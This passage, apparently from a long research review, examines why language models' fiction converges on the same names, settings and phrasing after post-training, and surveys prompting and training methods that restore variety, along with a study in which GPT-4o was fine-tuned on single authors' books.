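Familiarity here means the probability that the reference model gives to the response, and α is the strength of the bias. In the exact solution for preference training, the new model's probability is proportional to P_ref × exp(reward / β). Putting the biased reward into this formula adds a factor of exp(α log P_ref / β), which equals P_ref to the power α/β. The result is

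P_new(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(x, y) / β)

Only the power changes the relative probabilities of equally good responses. When α is positive, the power is greater than 1, so responses that were already likely become even more likely.

In the invented example of plain and literary stories, the model wrote 95% plain stories and 5% literary ones after SFT. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.9025 and 0.0025, and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves a literary share of about 0.3%. The chance of at least one literary story in 16 drops from 56% to about 4%, although the raters think both styles are equally good. This calculation treats each style as a single response, but real styles contain many different stories, and the formula applies to each story separately.

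The bias can make lighthouse stories more common even if they start out rare, as long as every other kind of story is rarer. If the sharpening is strong, a small lead is enough for them to dominate. Suppose lighthouse stories make up 3% of what a model writes after SFT, and 97 other kinds make up 1% each. If we again treat each kind as one response, a power of 2 raises the lighthouse share to 8.5%, a power of 4 to 46% and a power of 5 to 71%.

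### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness and checked whether the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. The more probable answer tended to get the higher rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these datasets, so not all of the results reflect human taste.

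If two answers are equally correct, the clearer one may still be more probable and more helpful. α would then partly reflect a justified preference for clarity. The test also provides little evidence about fiction. Sui's scoring model, which was trained on experts' preferences, gave slightly higher scores to surprising passages.

The measured bias is real but may be too weak to produce a strong collapse in long texts by this route. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 200-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.57/200 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power is then about 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7.

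Preference training also can't be the only cause, because some variety is lost before it starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore happened during SFT, which uses no preference pairs.

Language models now supply many of the ratings, so the bias might also come from them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this by having two families of 7-billion-parameter models each choose the better of two stories written by the other family. If post-training made models prefer predictable text, their choices should shift towards the more predictable story. The choices shifted by less than one percentage point at every stage of training, and the data rule out a shift of more than about five points even for the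 pairs that differed most in predictability. Training did make the judges' choices depend more on a story's length. The study used only small models and ten writing prompts, but it found no sign that trained judges drive the repetition.

### Asking for several stories at once

Developers can change preference training so that it rewards unusual responses, but people who use a finished model can only change the prompt. For them, Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks for five responses, each with its probability, sampled either from the full range of possible answers or only from the unlikely ones. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any prompt. The most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, but the most typical answer to a request for a range of jokes should be a varied set.

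One of their examples starts with the words "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, a model wrote three stories that all continued with "Elara vanished" and a cold side of the bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. People also rated how similar pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

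| Task | One response per request | List of responses | Responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced almost all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one prompt. That comparison included simple questions with many valid answers, where stating probabilities may matter less than for stories. The extra responses also take more time and money, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse when given the more complicated instructions.

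In the Tulu 3 results, direct requests after DPO produced poems with only 24% of the base model's diversity, while Verbalized Sampling preserved about 67%. Much of the variety missing from the model's default writing was therefore still reachable without changing the weights. But when a model writes five poems in one response, the earlier ones are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. Some of the diversity may come from this, and it may not match the base model's original range.

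Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, similarly found that models seldom used many of the words available to them. They generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, using prompts for 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other.

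### The safest story

Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many stories in Olmo's post-training data contain copyrighted characters or adult material, and alignment may teach the model to avoid both. That would leave the safest stories, about invented people with quaint jobs in quiet places. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) took up the idea in the press, linking the recurring hero to safety training. Hamilton and Mimno left testing the idea to future work.

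Avoidance alone would probably not be enough. One of the 11 words appears in 3.9% of the post-training stories. If four fifths of the stories were unsafe and none of those contained any of the words, avoiding the unsafe stories would raise the share to about 19%. To reach 88%, the model would have to avoid more than 95% of the stories it was trained on. Avoidance could still give lighthouse stories an initial advantage that some other process then amplified. Researchers could test the idea by training one copy of a model with the safety examples and another without them, then comparing how each answers a plain request.

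### Banning the favourite names

Removing the favourite words does not remove the tendency to have favourites. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared ways of reducing repeated names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. For most of the stories, the prompt supplied five pictures or words to include. The team measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

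Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. With ordinary prompts the chance was 7.3%, and nearly all of it was due to each model's established favourite names.

The team then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Collisions between the banned names almost disappeared, but collisions between other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma started naming characters Hemlock, and a version of Gemma trained to avoid clichés started using Fitzwilliam. The total still fell to about 1.6%, so the ban removed most of the repetition. But the names also became stranger, and in English stories the share found in official records of real first names fell from 52% to 20%.

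The formula for typicality bias would predict something like this, because banning the most likely names doesn't change the exponent that shifts probability toward the likeliest of the remaining ones. By the same logic, deleting every lighthouse from the training data might only make models favor the next most likely setting.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Verbalized Sampling cut collisions by 89%. The model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program picked one set. When models filled in the blanks without proposing five alternatives, Elara remained the top name in 8 of 19 models. Even with the alternatives, one Qwen model named about a tenth of its characters Elara throughout the run, because each request started with no record of earlier names. Keeping a count of used names and rejecting the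 overused ones brought the total reduction in collisions to 95%.

However, stories with new names still had similar plots. The average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312 when the five pictures or words were removed from the prompt, and telling the models to avoid clichéd names lowered it only to 0.309.

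## Training methods that reward varied writing

Developers can make varied writing the model's default by changing the training to counteract typicality bias, instead of relying on prompts such as Verbalized Sampling.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 421,330 human-written stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. Several people often answer the same prompt there, and readers upvote the answers they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the chosen response. They also computed each story's deviation, its average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt. They then multiplied the usual DPO loss for each pair by the chosen story's rescaled deviation.

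Suppose three people write stories for a prompt about a dog on the moon. Stories A and B are both adventures, and the distance between them is 0.2. Story C is about the dog's loneliness and is 0.6 from A and 0.7 from B. The rescaling sets the lowest deviation to 0 and the highest to 1, then multiplies all of them by the same number so that they sum to the number of stories.

| Story | Average distance from the others | Rescaled to 0–1 | Weight if chosen |
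|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.65 | 1 | 2.5 |

If readers preferred C to A, the pair counts two and a half times as much as in ordinary DPO, and if they preferred A to C, it is given zero weight. The weights never reverse the readers' choice, so a strange story that readers liked less is still the rejected response.

The rule discards some good stories, because the most typical answer to a prompt gets a weight of zero however many upvotes it has. For their best model, Chung and colleagues multiplied the square roots of each story's deviation in content and deviation in style, so the most typical story in either respect got zero. If a prompt had four stories, that could be half of them. When the team limited the data to four stories per prompt, the quality score fell. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the score but lost some of the added variety.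 The weighting also has no effect on prompts with only two stories, because the two are equally far from each other, and at least half of the 95,805 prompts had only two.

The team started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They trained another model to predict upvotes and used it to score quality. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored high for quality and low for diversity, while the human stories were far more diverse but scored lower for quality. The model trained with weighted DPO came close to the human stories in diversity of content and fell slightly short in diversity of style. Its quality score was close to that of the best chat models. The team gives these results as charts, and The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss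 of quality, but doesn't identify the models compared.

Some of this variety comes from the human data. Ordinary DPO on the same stories already produced more varied fiction than the chat models did, even when the team showed GPT-4o its earlier stories and asked for a very different one.

The quality score is only a rough guide, since its correlation with real upvotes was 0.51. Five of the researchers therefore compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They found the best story in the weighted model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time. The weighted model's set also had the best story more often than the ordinary DPO model's, by 50% to 34%, but that difference could be chance. The researchers judged the weighted model's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more varied than the DPO model's in 62% of comparisons and less varied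 in 26%.

However, they read only 100-word summaries, which hide clumsy prose. One published sample includes the sentence "It's wings appear to be too small", about a dragon. Asking which set contains the best story also favours varied sets, because a set needs only one good story to win. Some of the variety came from stories that ignored the prompt. For a prompt about a teleporter that carries a risk of demonic possession, one story follows a grandfather on holiday in Maui, and its summary mentions neither a teleporter nor a demon.

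### Choosing rare but good responses

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses go into the preference pairs. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method picks the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the chosen one and the most common of the low-scoring responses as the rejected one. A threshold sets how close to the highest or lowest score a response must be to qualify. At 0%, the pair is the best response and the worst. A higher threshold makes more responses eligible, which leaves more room to select for rarity.

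In the invented example, where plain and literary stories are equally good but 95% are plain, ordinary preference training would leave the shares unchanged. This rule would usually choose a literary story and reject a plain one, so the literary share would grow. If the model wrote new responses throughout training, the rule would start choosing plain stories over literary ones once literary stories became the majority, which should keep the two styles near an even split. With a fixed set of responses, the pairs would not reverse. When Lanchantin and colleagues had a model invent people, 54% of the names, cities and jobs were unique with new responses and 45% with a fixed set, compared with 9% for ordinary DPO with new responses.

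The abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over ordinary DPO, but that figure measures the diversity of the five-keyword lists that the trained model wrote for a story with a given title. An unmodified copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not the trained model, then wrote one-paragraph stories from the keywords. These stories contained 15% more distinct words than stories based on the DPO model's keywords, and their quality score was 2% lower.

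Chung and colleagues found that their weighting produced more variety than this selection rule. However, the comparison put the rule at a disadvantage because most of their prompts had too few stories to select from. When a prompt had only four stories, their version of the rule kept them all.

Training for one kind of variety can leave other kinds unchanged. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train for both quality and diversity of meaning, giving a set of responses a higher score when they differ in meaning. This measure could still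 miss an emotional arc shared by stories with different meanings.

### Training on tasks with many right answers

SFT data usually contains one answer to each prompt and doesn't show that many others would have been as good. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) puts many answers to the same task into each training example. It draws on more than 40 sources to build over 90 tasks, most of which have no single right answer. The tasks include predicting one person's answers to a survey, listing baby names, writing poems in a set form and simulating flips of a biased coin.

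Each example starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order. Some tasks also have an input for each answer, such as a survey question. As in ordinary SFT, the loss is computed only on the answers. About a fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to infer the task from the answers.

When the model predicts the first answer, it can usually use only the description. The loss is then smallest when the model's probabilities match each answer's share of the data, as with the plain and literary stories. For later answers, the model can also use the earlier ones. Suppose the coins in the data are equally likely to have any bias. Before any flips, the best prediction for heads is 50%. After three heads in four flips, it is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. A model that stays at 50% or jumps to 100% has a higher loss on average. Sorensen and colleagues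 call this kind of adjustment in-context steerability. A model needs it to write an email in a user's style from a few samples.

Ordinary post-training often weakens steerability. Across all tasks, chat models predicted answers significantly less accurately than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurately in only 7. Applying Spectrum Tuning to pretrained models mostly preserved their steerability. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons on tasks from new sources, the tuned models matched the accuracy of their pretrained versions in 10, were more accurate in 3 and were less accurate in 2.

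The method also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. The table gives the average calibration error over five test sets. It also gives the yield, which is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts, averaged over 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. The prompts for these tasks included a description but no examples.

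| Model | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, chat version | Calibration error, Spectrum Tuning | Yield, better of pretrained and chat | Yield, Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.9 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 37.4 |

The chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were badly overconfident or underconfident, but Llama's chat version was better calibrated than its pretrained version, so chat training doesn't always worsen calibration. Chat and pretrained models both produced few distinct valid answers, for different reasons. Chat models gave valid answers over 70% of the time but kept repeating them, while pretrained models gave varied answers, fewer than 20% of them valid.

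Sorensen and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, using Gemma and two sets of 100 prompts. Annotators judged whether each response was valid but did not rate its quality. On one set, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning produced significantly more distinct valid responses than the pretrained and chat versions. On the other, it beat the chat version but only matched the pretrained one, perhaps because it often ignored requirements such as "In five words". The team suspects that the method works best for short outputs. Jo's game-show training, which also taught a model a distribution of short answers, left many stories unfinished.

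The choice of data mattered. Training on 3,900 examples of general knowledge and skills, in the same format, gave an average yield of 12.7. The same number of examples from the team's own collection gave 21.8, and the full set of 38,800 gave 36.7. The full training also raised the average yield of the chat versions from 11.7 to 33.4. A single pass of further training could therefore supply most of the missing breadth.

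On standard tests of ability, the tuned models do about as well as pretrained models and worse than chat models. The tuned models are not designed for conversation, and they follow descriptions regardless of content. A public assistant would also need safety training, which might narrow its answers again.

### Teaching one model when to switch

Another approach generates text using both a base model, for variety, and its aligned chat version, for control. In a method called BACo, both models predict the next token and a program chooses which model's token to use. It uses the chat model for punctuation, formatting and any token that is easy to predict. It uses the base model where many continuations are plausible, such as for the noun after "She opened the". This requires running two models at once.

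Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, used such text to train a single model:

1. They selected 4,000 writing prompts from the Tulu 3 SFT data and generated three responses to each with BACo.
2. A program placed markers around every stretch that came from the base model, and around stretches to which both models gave nearly the same probability.
3. The team fine-tuned the chat model on the marked text with a low-rank adapter.

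The model learns to write the markers itself. In the training data, base-model prose follows an opening marker, so when the model writes that marker, such prose becomes more likely until it writes the closing one. The data contains examples of both kinds of writing and of when to switch between them.

These results are for stories by Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence and relevance are out of 5, and the writing score is out of 10.

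| Version | Average distance | Vendi score | Structural diversity | Coherence | Relevance | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.309 | 2.91 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| BACo, two models | 0.255 | 3.50 | 0.374 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 5.73 |
| Trained without markers | 0.444 | 3.98 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 4.75 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

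Average distance rose by 48% over the chat model. Sahu and colleagues also report a 63% gain in structural diversity, but that figure matches the rise in the Vendi score, which they compute from meaning. Their structural measure rose by 49%. For this measure, GPT-5-mini treats each story as a graph of characters, events and their order, then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another, relative to the size of the larger graph. Swapping two events counts as a change, but renaming a character doesn't.

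The team says that the method doesn't sacrifice quality, and Llama's writing score, which comes from a model trained on human preferences about prose, did rise. But the relevance and coherence scores, which GPT-5-mini assigned, fell for all five models tested. Relevance is the study's closest measure of instruction following, and Llama's relevance score dropped by 0.6 points. The prose may have improved while the stories followed the request less closely.

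Training on the same text without the markers raised the average distance almost as much, so most of the added variety did not depend on them. The markers made more difference to the writing score. Oddly, BACo's own stories had a lower average distance than the chat model's, even though training on BACo's text raised the average distance. Fine-tuning on many kinds of writing request may account for some of the increase. The team could have checked this by training another copy on the same prompts with ordinary responses.

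Training on 2,020 responses to story prompts, a narrower set, gave a structural diversity of 0.334, compared with 0.417 for 2,000 responses to general writing prompts. But the Vendi score was higher for the story prompts, at 3.6 against 2.9, so the evidence that broader coverage increases diversity is mixed.

Three students compared sets of five short stories by the Llama chat model and CreativeInstruct. They judged CreativeInstruct's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. They disagreed so much about quality that the team left those ratings out. In one example, where the stories are about the only person who remembers yesterday, four of the chat model's five stories begin "I woke up to an eerie silence", as does one of CreativeInstruct's five. Among the stories for a single prompt, the share of names that were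 unique rose from 18% to 37%.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes combining the weights of a base model and a chat model rather than their outputs. The researchers first continue pretraining the base model on creative writing. To restore its ability to follow instructions, they then add the difference between the original chat model's weights and the original base model's, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. That difference probably also contains whatever narrowed the chat model's writing, so a larger multiplier may increase control but reduce variety.

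### Data, costs and judges

The studies used different prompts and measures, so their gains can't be compared directly.

| Study | Training data | Effect on other abilities | Who or what judged the output | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 421,330 human stories with upvotes | Not tested | A model trained on upvotes; five of the researchers | 8 billion |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | For keywords, 100 of the model's own responses to each of 5,000 titles | Not tested | A reward model | 8 billion |
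| Sorensen and colleagues | 38,800 examples from many sources | Similar to pretrained models, below chat models | Programs; annotators, for validity only | 14 billion |
| Sahu and colleagues | 12,000 responses written by two models | Lower relevance; no clear loss in mathematics | GPT-5-mini; a writing reward model; three students | 32 billion |

CreativeInstruct needs the least data, but producing that data requires access to a base model. Weighted DPO needs several rated answers to the same prompt, which few collections besides WritingPrompts contain. Spectrum Tuning can reuse existing surveys and lists, but developers would still have to turn the resulting model into an assistant.

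Sahu and colleagues came closest to comparing the approaches directly. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with Creative Preference Optimization, another method that adds creativity to preference training. It scored slightly lower than CreativeInstruct for structural diversity (0.514) and also lower for relevance (3.09). In that test, changing the preferences reduced relevance more than training on mixed text did, and produced no more variety.

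CreativeInstruct raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on one mathematics test from 37.4% to 42.4% and left it about the same on another. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then added 3.5 points on the first test, whether or not the model had received the creative training. On the second test, it added 5 points for the model with creative training and 0.6 points for the model without it, so a more varied starting point may help a model explore different solutions.

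None of these studies tested its method at the scale of a leading model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the smallest structural gain of the five CreativeInstruct models, at 3%, and its writing score fell from 7.39 to 6.32. This may be due to its training text rather than its size, because Alibaba has not released the model's base version and the team had to train it on text from the older Qwen2.5.

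## Fine-tuning on a single author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, on the complete works of one author at a time. Readers trained in creative writing mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations of well-known authors when the model was only prompted. After fine-tuning, they preferred its imitations to those by human writers.

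### The contest

The team recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students of leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs). Five doctoral students in English literature helped the team choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz, and one passage by each. The writers received a summary of the passage, 20 other excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style, then wrote their own version in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit, and earned $75 for each version.

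GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt and each wrote one excerpt per author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain then compared pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written excerpt in each pair, and judged style by choosing the one closer to the author's original passage, which they were shown. The team did not enter original passages by authors such as Han Kang as competing excerpts, because readers might have recognised them, so the study compared the models' excerpts with imitations by talented early-career writers.

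### From books to training pairs

For fine-tuning, the team used only 30 of the authors, all of them living. They wanted to examine how generative AI might affect living authors' livelihoods, and they limited the number because of the cost of training a model for each author. They bought the authors' books and turned them into training data in three steps:

1. They cut each book into self-contained excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
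2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt, who appears in it and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
3. The description became part of an instruction to write an excerpt of that length in the named author's style. The author's own text became the response.

This method is called instruction backtranslation, and Weaver's developers had applied it to a broad range of professional writing. Here the team trained each model on a single author's books, leaving out the passage used in the contest. Most models were trained on three passes through the books, but the models for Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Haruki Murakami and Salman Rushdie were trained on only one.

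In the contest, the fine-tuned models received only an instruction like those in training, with no sample excerpts, so the style had to come from their weights. Each model contributed one excerpt, which was compared with all three human versions. The team replaced outputs that left out content or copied the original, and had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies. They describe no such clean-up for the human excerpts, so the clean-up may have given the models a small advantage in quality.

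### The reversal

The study reports its main results as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine text with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the odds of the human text are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a higher one favours the machine text. The odds ratio is the square of the ratio of wins to losses, which makes a preference look stronger than it is. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the machine text winning 74% of comparisons, or just under three wins for every loss.

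Trained readers chose the human text over the prompted models' text 73% of the time for quality and 71% for style (odds ratios of 0.13 and 0.16). For the fine-tuned models, the odds ratios were 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the machine text.

| Model | Trained readers, quality | Trained readers, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
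|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3 | 32.0 | 62.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3 | 38.0 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3 | 16.7 | 50.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.3 |

The trained readers' new preference was clear for style but modest for quality (95% confidence interval 52% to 64%). The improvement in quality also looks smaller if the baseline is Claude, which came fairly close to the human writers without fine-tuning. The prompted results cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned results only 30, but with both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won most comparisons for 29 of those 30 authors on style and 28 on quality.

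General readers had already preferred the prompted models' prose on quality, though their agreement with one another was barely above chance. The first version of the study had only 131 general readers, and their preferences after fine-tuning looked much like those of the trained readers. With the larger sample, general readers favoured the fine-tuned models more strongly.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same contest by the majority vote of the three trained readers on each pair. When the models worked from a prompt, the majority chose the human text in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for style. After fine-tuning, the majority chose the machine text in 62.2% of pairs for quality and 81.1% for style. These percentages come from the same judgments, so they don't add independent evidence. Majority votes also tend to magnify a preference.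 If three readers each independently chose the human text 73% of the time, the human text would win the majority in about 82% of pairs.

### Losing the assistant's habits

Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30), and none of the human ones. Its scores rose with the share of clichés in an excerpt (a correlation of 0.60), and trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt with a high score. But clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and these readers' choices, so the readers probably disliked other features of the prose too.

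Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the link between a text's detection as machine-written and readers' preferences largely disappeared after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning removed the signs of machine writing instead of just hiding them. But only one fine-tuned excerpt was still flagged, so their data provide little evidence of how readers would respond to fine-tuned texts that still had those signs.

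The imitations of Tony Tulathimutte show how fine-tuning changed the prose. In the passage, a man comes out to his family and colleagues by email and gets a disappointingly mild response. A prompted model wrote that the following weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and two of the three trained readers criticized the simile. The fine-tuned model described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button". All three readers preferred the human version to the prompted one. They also preferred the fine-tuned version to the human one and praised the fine-tuned version's narrative voice.

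### Latent ability or new learning

In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said he was most surprised by how much the outcome depended on how the team used the models. GPT-4o may already have been able to write this well, in which case fine-tuning changed only its default writing, or it may have learned something new from the books.

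The low cost is weak evidence that the writing ability was already latent in the model. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. But OpenAI charges by the token, regardless of how much the model learns from each one.

Tulathimutte had published only two books. At the lengths the team gives for typical books and excerpts, these would yield between 150 and 640 training pairs, fewer than the 1,000 examples behind LIMA's claim that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use. His model still won 55% of comparisons on quality, close to an even split, but only 18% on style, the lowest for any author. A small amount of data may therefore be enough to improve on the assistant's prose but not to capture an unusual voice, though one excerpt from one model can't establish this.

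Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the size of an author's training set and readers' preferences. More text should have helped if the model had to learn each voice from scratch. However, 30 authors are too few to rule out a substantial effect. From the smallest training set (0.89 million tokens) to the largest (10.9 million), the confidence interval for the change in preference runs from −17 to +23 percentage points for quality and from −19 to +37 for style. The token counts probably include repeated passes, since 0.89 million tokens is several times what two books usually contain. If so, they understate how much the amount of original text varied, because the models for some prolific authors were trained for one pass instead of three.

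An aligned model can also retain literary material that it doesn't produce by default. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on one novelist's books led chat models to recite other authors' books they had memorized in pretraining, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories hardly did. Reciting a book is a different ability from writing a new passage in its style, but GPT-4o probably knew many of the 30 authors' books before it was fine-tuned.

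The case for new learning is that each model trained on all of its author's writing that the team could use. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts did, so the two methods also differed in how much of the author's text they used. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how accessible an ability is by the length of the program needed to reach it. They would count the books as part of that program, so even two books would make it long.

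The model's output doesn't settle the question either. The fine-tuned imitation of Díaz mentions "fukú", the curse in his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, although the word doesn't appear in the original passage. GPT-4o could have learned the word from the fine-tuning data or from pretraining.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing two groups of authors. One group's books would be in the model's pretraining data, while the other group would have published everything after the data's cutoff date. For each author, they would fine-tune one copy of the model on the author's own books and another on the same amount of prose by other novelists. Both copies would receive the same 20 sample excerpts in the prompt.

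If the copies trained on other novelists did just as well, fine-tuning would mainly have released a general ability to write literary prose. If training on the author's own books was necessary, but worked equally well for familiar and new authors, the copy would have learned the voice from those books. If training on those books helped only with familiar authors, that would suggest fine-tuning had revived knowledge from pretraining. The researchers should also give the excerpts to the pretrained version of the model, to see how well it imitated the authors before alignment. They would need an open model, because OpenAI has not released the pretrained version of GPT-4o.

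### An unused surplus of writing ability

In 2023, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested that language models could write much better than their users realised. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* argued that people who judged the models by ChatGPT were mostly judging the effects of preference training and deliberate tuning, which had made its prose dull. A dull story from a chatbot therefore sets only a lower limit on the underlying model's ability. Gwern wondered whether base models had unused writing ability that might suddenly become available with the release of a new open base model, perhaps combined with a better sampling method.

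*Generative AI mode collapse*, also by Gwern, explains why such a surplus might go unused. Post-training makes individual answers look better, while the loss of variety is visible only across many answers. Other developers then train their models on ChatGPT's output, and those models pick up its habits even without preference training.

The fine-tuning results partly fit this prediction. After training that cost less than $300 per author, a chat model that wrote poorly by default produced prose that trained readers preferred. But the improvement came from fine-tuning a closed chat model on an author's books, while Gwern expected it to come from an open base model. If GPT-4o learned the necessary skills from those books, the result is little evidence of a surplus.

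A lower limit on a model's ability also doesn't show how much higher the true ability is, so Gwern's conclusion that the underlying model must be much better doesn't follow. The direct evidence is mixed, since base models did well for originality in West and Potts's poetry contests but badly in the Olmo 3 story comparisons.

Better prompts might reach some of the surplus without fine-tuning. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern proposes a very long prompt with a manual of style, sample questions and answers, and many examples of what to avoid. Adding more of an author's work to the prompt may not be enough. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that imitation worked best with five. Neither that test nor the 20-excerpt prompts in the contest included examples of bad writing, so Gwern's proposal is still largely untested.

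### One narrow model per author

Each of these datasets contained only one author's books, yet the models' prose improved. For a particular request, the breadth of the data may matter less than whether it includes the kind of writing requested.

That narrowness could still damage the models' other abilities. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether the models could still hold a conversation, solve math problems or write in any other style. In Jo's experiment, training on game-show answers left many stories unfinished, which shows that such losses can appear on tasks very different from the one trained on. The contest also did not measure how much responses from the same model vary, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt.

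The excerpts were also too short to test plot, structure or character development, and the prompt had already supplied the events. A 100,000-word novel would need more than 220 excerpts of 450 words, and someone would have to plan the events of each one and keep them consistent. The team estimates that a trained writer would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The median cost of $81 for a fine-tuned model covers the raw text but not the planning and editing.

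## Writing quality in GPT-5.2 and the Claude models of 2026

Chakrabarty and colleagues improved GPT-4o's prose with further training, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say their own companies' training has sometimes made a model's prose worse. In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the writing in GPT-5.2, "I think we just screwed that up." In September an Anthropic engineer reportedly gave a similar account of several Claude models. Both blamed a focus on technical work but described different causes.

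### GPT-5.2

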